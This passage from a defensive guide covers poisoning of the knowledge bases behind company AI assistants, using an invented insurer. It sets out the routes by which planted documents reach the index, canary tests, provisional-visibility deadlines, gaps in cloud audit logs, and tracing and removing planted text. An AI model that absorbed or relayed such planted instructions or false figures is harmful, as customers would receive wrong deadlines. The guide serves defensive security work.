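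Programs that sign automatically create a similar gap. If the insurer's nightly copy job signed every file it placed in bucket A, letters from the public would carry the insurer's signature. A person or program should sign only what it wrote or checked. Many sources cannot provide signatures. Customers who send letters through a web form, for example, have no signing keys. For files from these sources, the connector can record the source and, where the service supplies it, the account that uploaded the file.

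The index should keep this information with every chunk, for example as a trust label that classifies the writer as the insurer, a partner or the public. The ingestion program has to assign the label from the source's inventory record, not from metadata that an outsider can write. The assistant can then show the label to users or exclude documents labelled public when it answers questions about payments. Because an unused label has no effect, the auditor should check which searches use it.

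For the most open sources, a separate index is safer than a label because a search of the main index cannot return documents stored elsewhere. With labels, public documents can appear in answers if a developer forgets to add the filter to even one search. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the security non-profit OWASP, similarly recommends detailed access controls and strict separation of datasets within a vector database. The stated purpose is to keep groups of users from reading each other's data, but the separation also limits which searches can return a planted document. The entry also names unverified data providers as a source of poisoning.

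On 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language model applications, with recommended countermeasures for each. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, and the list also includes data poisoning and weaknesses in vector databases. An auditor can use the list to check for missed categories of risk. It covers far more than document ingestion, so following it does not replace checking who can write to each source.

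### Checking first or showing provisionally

Screening takes time, so the company has to decide whether users can retrieve a document while the checks are running. It can keep every new document out of answers until the document passes. Or it can make the document available provisionally, which suits a news service whose users want reports within seconds but lets a planted document influence answers until the checks finish.

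*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes making new documents retrievable immediately and setting a deadline for checking them. A document that passes its checks before the deadline stays retrievable. If the checks are late, the system hides the document and restores it only if it later passes. A separate timer enforces the deadline, so a long queue at the checking program cannot postpone it.

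The protection can be written as an inequality. Unvetted exposure, $E_u$, is the time during which users can retrieve a document that has not passed its checks. $T_p$ is the deadline, counted from the moment the document becomes retrievable, and $\delta_{\text{hide}}$ is the enforcement delay, the time the system needs to stop returning the document once the deadline has passed:

$$E_u \le T_p + \delta_{\text{hide}}$$

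The enforcement delay can be a significant part of the total time a document stays retrievable. In one configuration of the vector database Milvus, the delay reached about 0.43 seconds for the slowest 5% of documents. With a one-second deadline, such a document could stay retrievable for about 1.43 seconds.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 600 newsgroup posts with planted texts added. They slowed the checking program so that a queue built up. Without a deadline, users' searches retrieved planted texts a median of 34 times. With a one-second deadline, the median fell to 7. Checking documents before they could be retrieved reduced the median to zero, but harmless documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear, compared with 3 milliseconds under the provisional method.

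The deadline made a difference only when there was a queue. When the checks kept up, the median was 3 with or without it. During the queue, all six harmless documents in each test run also disappeared when their deadline passed, and most came back about five seconds later. A user could therefore get an answer, ask again and find that the first answer's source had gone.

These figures come from tests in which the checks always gave the right verdict. The inequality limits how long an unchecked document stays visible, but not how long a bad document stays once it passes. Xu and colleagues also tried a real detector. It caught 125 of 128 planted texts of the kind it was built for, but only 4 of 64 that used a different method, and it rejected 65 of 320 harmless texts. When they replayed its decisions in the system, the planted texts it had approved stayed in the index until the end of the test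 whatever the deadline, so a better detector would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

For most company assistants, verifying first is the better choice. The insurer's connectors run once a day or once a week, so a few extra seconds make no difference. If a person does the checking, documents would stay provisional for hours or days, which is long enough for a planted instruction to do damage. Showing documents provisionally makes sense only where users need them within seconds and a wrong answer would do little harm.

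### The insurer's screening rules

The insurer decides to verify first for every source. As before, the details are invented.

| Source | Check before indexing | Trust label | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: policy wordings | Policy team's signature, comparison with the list of approved figures | Insurer | Main |
| B: claims letters | File-type limit, rendering and OCR, instruction detector | Public | Separate, for the claims team only |
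| C: building contractors' site | Employee approves the extracted text, comparison with approved figures | Contractor | Main |
| D: repair partner's files | Hash match for approved manuals, employee approval of extracted text for everything else | Partner | Main |
| F: shared drive for outside work | Employee approves the extracted text after each change | Named outsider | Main, for employees who can open the file |

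B gets only automatic checks because nobody has time to read every letter twice. A false statement in a letter can still reach the claims index, but claims handlers can see from the label that the text came from a member of the public, whose account they would normally question.

Moving the 900 letters leaves 37,500 documents in the main index. Outsiders can write to the sources of 3,450 of them, or about 9%, but their changes now wait for approval. In the first test, the auditor finds that the extractor drops footers from Word files. The insurer replaces the extractor and reprocesses all its Word documents, because the old chunks may lack limits and exceptions that the policy team put in the footers.

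The new checks apply only to incoming files, so the insurer also runs them once on the documents already in the main index, starting with the 350 that used to have open editing links.

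## Testing the audit, watching the sources and removing planted content

The insurer has closed some routes and put checks on the others, but the auditor has judged most of them from settings, records and what people said. To see what happens in practice, the auditor runs a canary test, sending a harmless marked document (the canary) through each route an outsider could use and checking whether the assistant can retrieve it. The owners of the assistant and of every source must agree first, and for bucket D that includes the repair partner.

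### Running a canary test

Each canary contains one made-up fact that nobody could guess or would ask about by chance, such as "The Marlow Quince register is in cabinet 58." Every route gets a different fact, so the answer shows which route the document took. An ordinary sentence works better than a random code because vector search compares meaning and may not match an arbitrary string. The fact must not concern anything real, such as a claim deadline, because a customer might receive it.

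The test has four steps:

1. Add the canary using only the access an outsider would have, and note the time.
2. Ask the matching question at regular intervals, and record when the canary first appears among the retrieved passages.
3. Delete the canary from the place where the outsider would have put it, and keep asking.
4. Record when it last appears.

The auditor reads the list of retrieved passages as well as the answer, because a model can receive the canary without mentioning it. If the auditor asks every hour, each recorded time is accurate to within an hour. The auditor doesn't stop after one miss following the deletion, because of the enforcement delay described earlier. In tests by Xu and colleagues on a small local version of Milvus, 29–48% of searches made immediately after text was hidden still returned it.

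The auditor also needs a control, which is a canary that an authorised employee adds in the normal way. If the control never appears, something is wrong with the test.

The assistant retrieves a canary easily because no genuine document competes with it. The test therefore shows whether a file can get into the index, but not whether a false claim deadline would outrank the real one. To test the comparison with approved figures, the auditor should use a copy of the system that customers cannot reach.

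### The insurer's results

The auditor asks each question every hour for 14 days, which is twice the longest connector delay in the inventory. The auditor then deletes the canaries that appeared and keeps asking the questions for up to 14 more days. The results are invented.

| Route | Who asks | Expected | First retrieved | Last retrieved after deletion | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy team adds a signed file to A (control) | Customer | Within 1 day | 9 hours | 15 hours | Test works |
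| Stranger attaches a letter to the claims form | Claims handler | Within 2 days | 31 hours | Still there after 14 days | Removal fails |
| The same letter | Customer | Never | Never | | Separate index works |
| Contractor adds a file to C's contractor site | Customer | After approval | 20 hours after approval | 13 hours | Approval works |
| Contractor edits an approved file on that site | Customer | After approval | 6 hours, with no approval | 18 hours | Open route |
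| Partner adds a manual to D | Customer | After monthly review | Never | | Held for review |
| Outside Google account shares a file with an employee (F) | That employee | Never | Never | | Drive refused the share |
| Outsider adds a file to the shared drive in F | Employee | After approval | Never | | Inconclusive |

The contractor's edit is the most urgent finding because it reached customers without approval. That site required approval for new files but not for changed ones. The insurer applies the rule it already uses for F, which requires an employee to approve the text after each change.

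The claims letter was indexed as expected, but it stayed in the index after the auditor deleted the original from bucket B. The nightly job had already copied the letter to the bucket that the connector reads. The job copies new files but ignores deletions, so a planted letter would also have survived the deletion of its original. The auditor would have missed this if the test had ended when the letter was first retrieved.

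Three canaries didn't appear, and the auditor can explain why. Drive blocked the share, the manual is in the review queue, and the customer's search doesn't cover the claims index. The file in F didn't appear either, but that was because the connector skipped its format. An outsider might have succeeded with a different format, so the auditor repeats the test with a Word file and a PDF.

A retrieval can fail for many other reasons. For example, the connector may not have run yet, the chunk may have ranked just below the top five, or the person asking may not have had permission to read the file. For Bedrock, ingestion logs can distinguish some of these causes, but the company has to set them up after creating the knowledge base. The logs record each file's status, such as indexed, ignored, deleted or failed, with the time and often a reason, according to AWS's *Monitor knowledge bases using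 CloudWatch Logs*. A file listed as indexed entered the knowledge base, even if no question has retrieved it.

Even ten misses in a row don't rule out a route, because by the 3/*n* rule of thumb it could still work up to 30% of the time. Ten copies of the same file may also all fail for the same reason, so the auditor should vary the format, the day and the wording of the question.

### Which logs record new files

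A canary test covers a few weeks, and after that the insurer depends on its logs. The security team can practise by searching the logs for each canary upload without being told when it happened.

| Service | New and changed files | Changes to access |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | CloudTrail data events, off by default | CloudTrail management events, on by default |
| Google Cloud Storage | Data Access audit logs, off by default | Admin Activity audit logs, always on |
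| Azure Storage | Resource logs, off by default | Activity log, on by default |
| Google Drive | Drive log events, for supported editions | The same log, with a gap for files that outsiders own |
| SharePoint and OneDrive | Microsoft 365 audit log, on by default | The same log |

By default, all three bucket services log who changed a bucket's permissions but not who added a file. If a company turns on logging for added files only after it finds a planted document, the log will not cover files added before then.

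On Amazon, object writes don't appear in CloudTrail's ordinary event history, and logging them costs extra, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. The company can limit the cost by logging only writes to the buckets that feed the assistant. A bucket's owner also receives log entries for other accounts' requests, so the log can show a partner's uploads. The log lists uploads through presigned URLs under the program that created the URL, so the company needs its own record of which claims form visitor received each URL.

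Google's logs have a more serious gap. A company can choose to log data writes, which include creating a file, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. But resources open to *allUsers* or *allAuthenticatedUsers* do not generate audit logs, partly to protect users' identities, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. The buckets that strangers can reach most easily therefore have no audit log of new files. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* recommends tracking that access with a separate kind of log, called usage logs. The change that opened the bucket should still be in the Admin Activity log.

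Azure does not collect resource logs until someone creates a diagnostic setting, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*. In Microsoft's list of log categories, the one to select for new files is StorageWrite.

On Google Drive, the company's log records outsiders' edits to its own files and their uploads to its shared drives. But when an outsider shares their own file with an employee, only the outsider's organisation logs the event, according to Google Workspace's *Drive log events*. GeminiJack used this route. The company's log also lists outsiders as anonymous unless someone shared the file with them by name or through a group, and it omits their IP addresses. If a stranger edits a procedure through an open link, the company can see that the text changed but not who changed it.

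### Events that deserve an alert

The insurer cannot look at every log entry, so it sets alerts for events that don't match the inventory.

One alert flags any write to bucket A by someone outside the policy team, the only group that should add files there. Such a write is worth investigating within the hour. The same alert would be useless for bucket B, where the form's program uploads every file on behalf of unknown customers.

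Another covers new outside owners. Because of the gap in Drive's log, the insurer finds these by comparing the owners' addresses in the index after each sync with those from the previous sync. If a file has a new outside owner, either the block on incoming files has failed or someone has made an exception.

New links and guests also need watching. Microsoft records `AnonymousLinkCreated` when someone makes a link that works for anyone, and `AnonymousLinkUsed` when someone opens it. `AddedToSecureLink` and `SharingInvitationAccepted` can show that a named outsider has gained access, and a field in the record marks guests. For source C, the insurer sets an alert for any of these events outside the contractors' site.

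The insurer also wants to know about changed data sources, because pointing a connector at a different bucket can replace thousands of documents at once. Elastic's detection rule for Bedrock covers these changes. It runs every five minutes and raises an alert the first time, within a set history window, that a particular person or program successfully does any of the following:

- creates, changes or deletes a data source
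- changes or deletes a knowledge base
- starts an ingestion job
- adds documents to the index or deletes them directly

For a new or changed source, Elastic advises checking that the bucket belongs to the organisation and that someone requested the change. If nobody did, the organisation should suspend the source, restore the documents to a known good state and replace the credentials used to make the change.

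The rule covers configuration and ingestion commands, but not files arriving in a bucket. If a stranger adds a leaflet to a connected bucket and the usual nightly program starts the sync, the rule won't raise an alert when the leaflet enters the index, because that program has already started hundreds of syncs. The rule can also miss a change by an employee who often edits data sources, since only the first occurrence counts as new. Direct additions aren't logged unless the company turns on Bedrock's data events. The insurer should use the rule alongside the alert for unknown writers and have someone confirm every change to a data source.

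### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Many planted documents will not trigger an alert, and the company will learn about them from a wrong answer. Suppose that before the insurer fixes the approval step on the contractors' site, a customer asks how soon emergency roof repairs must start. The assistant says ten days, but the correct answer is 24 hours.

The investigation starts with the passages that the model received for that answer. Running the question again may not retrieve the same passages, because the index may have changed. CloudTrail treats Bedrock's retrieval requests as data events, which it does not log by default, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. The insurer should have its assistant save each question, the identifiers and exact text of the passages, and the answer.

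*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, May 2026) uses such a record to find the words responsible for a wrong answer. The method first hides the text that matches the wrong answer and asks the model again. This one extra request is often enough to identify the words. If it isn't, the method hides whole passages one at a time. When hiding a passage removes the wrong answer, the method tests the sentences in that passage the same way, then the phrases, and finally trims the phrase to the shortest part responsible. For the insurer, this might be the words "within ten days" in an otherwise correct procedure.

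The researchers scored the method by how well the characters it marked matched the planted ones. If $P$ is the share of marked characters that were planted and $R$ is the share of planted characters that it marked, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A method that flags 80 characters of a 100-character planted sentence and nothing else has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.8$, for a score of 0.89. A method that flags the whole 1,000-character passage containing the sentence has $P = 0.1$ and $R = 1$, for a score of 0.18.

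Across five attacks and six models, Cui and Liu report average scores for their new method of 0.86–0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69–0.96 on MS MARCO. Methods that flag whole passages scored at most 0.34, but they weren't designed to do what the score measures. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adapted three older methods to mark shorter text. On the four open models, these scored 0.31–0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.25–0.70 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.85–0.98 and 0.77–0.95 for the new method.

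The method works best when the wrong answer appears word for word in a passage. If a planted document gives a false daily rate and the model multiplies it by seven, the figure in the answer appears nowhere in the text. The method also assumes that only one or a few passages are responsible. The researchers did not test whether removing those passages still works after re-indexing. The insurer can use the method to find the planted document, but should then compare the whole document with its last approved version, because whoever planted the false content may have changed other sentences too.

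### How widely to remove

Someone who has planted one document may have planted others. Lineage, the record of where each chunk came from, lets the insurer find related documents without waiting for more wrong answers. Xu and colleagues store each vector with its document, source, version, ingestion batch, the passage it was cut from and the embedding model's version. For a shared drive, the insurer also needs the last editor's name, which it has to get from the drive's log.

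In the example, SharePoint's log shows that a contractor's account made the edit, and the contractor reports that someone had stolen the password a week earlier. The insurer could hide the one file, every file from the same sync, everything the account has changed since the theft, or the whole site. The numbers are invented.

| What the insurer hides | Files hidden | Planted files missed | Harmless files hidden |
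|---|---|---|---|
| The traced file | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Files from the same sync | 20 | 2 | 19 |
| Files the account changed since the theft | 14 | 0 | 11 |
| The whole contractors' site | 250 | 0 | 247 |

Hiding one file leaves two planted ones in the index. Hiding the site removes all three but also 247 harmless files, so the assistant can no longer answer ordinary questions about repairs. Hiding the 20 files from the same sync is a poor choice, even though they outnumber the 14, because the thief made the edits on different days.

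The insurer doesn't know the values in the last two columns when it has to decide, so it chooses what to remove based on the evidence. A stolen password suggests removing everything written from that account. A faulty ingestion run would suggest removing the batch, and a bucket with a new owner would suggest removing the whole source. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend the narrowest scope that the evidence justifies. In their test, removal by source, batch and individual item all caught every planted text, while collateral removal of harmless content was about 83%, 43% and 0%, respectively. The 0% depended on knowing exactly which items were planted, which an investigator seldom knows from one bad answer.

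Hiding a file is reversible, so the insurer can hide more files than it expects to delete. It hides all 14 files, has someone who knows the procedures read them the same day, and returns the 11 harmless ones to the index.

### Hide, delete, rebuild and test again

The insurer then removes the planted text in this order:

1. Save the files, chunks and log entries as evidence.
2. Hide the affected chunks from every search.
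3. Block the stolen account, and restore the approved versions of the files in SharePoint.
4. Delete the old chunks and rebuild them from the restored files.
5. Clear saved answers and any copies in other indexes.
6. Ask the original question again, in several wordings, and check the retrieved passages.

Hiding the planted content comes early because it takes effect almost at once, while a deletion in the source takes effect only at the next sync. In the canary test, the control in bucket A remained retrievable for 15 hours after its deletion. The source files have to be restored before the rebuild, or the connector will collect the false text again.

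A small public experiment shows what happens if a company corrects the source and stops there. Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (Chinese for "data poisoning and knowledge base contamination"), used an invented refund policy. The approved version allowed 30 days for a refund, and an outside editor's unreviewed version allowed 180. Eric asked about the policy five times in each of four states:

| State | Version in the source | Questions for which the model received the 180-day version |
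|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 30 days | 0 of 5 |
| After the edit and a rebuild | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| After the edit was revoked, before a rebuild | 30 days | 5 of 5 |
| After a second rebuild | 30 days | 0 of 5 |

In the third state, an administrator looking at the source would have seen the correct policy while the assistant was still reading the false one. All 20 results matched the predictions Eric had recorded beforehand. That isn't surprising, because the experiment had a single document, matched words instead of vectors and deliberately left the old copy in place. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in real systems. The likely causes are ordinary, such as a failed rebuild, a stuck queue or a cache that keeps answers too long.

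On Bedrock, the ingestion logs can help confirm the deletion because they record how many of a document's chunks the system deleted and how many it failed to delete. If a procedure had 12 chunks and the log shows 11 deletions and one failure, the remaining chunk could be the one with the false deadline.

Restoring a backup can bring planted text back months later. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent marker for each revoked item and applying these markers whenever someone restores or rebuilds the index, for as long as any copy exists. Staff may also have pasted the false text into other documents, or a writing assistant may have, as in the Word attack. The insurer should search all its sources, including those that outsiders cannot write to, for the planted sentence.

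### What faster removal is worth

The earlier estimate for a planted claims letter assumed that it stayed in the main index for 30 days and caused 180 wrong answers. With removal after two days, the estimate falls to

$$2{,}000 \times 0.5\% \times 60\% \times 2 = 12$$

If only the claims team can search the letters, as the insurer now requires, the number of questions falls from 2,000 to 100 and the average number of wrong answers is 0.6.

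The two-day target is hard to meet because it covers both noticing the letter and removing it. Deleting the original and waiting could take the whole two days, because even after the insurer fixes the nightly job, the deletion has to pass through that job and then the daily sync. Hiding the chunk directly leaves nearly all of that time for noticing the letter. No alert will detect a false deadline in an ordinary letter, so the insurer adds a button for reporting wrong answers and has someone check the reports every working day. Staff can also use the saved passages to find the conversations in which the assistant used the letter, and contact the people who received the 12 wrong answers before they miss a real deadline.
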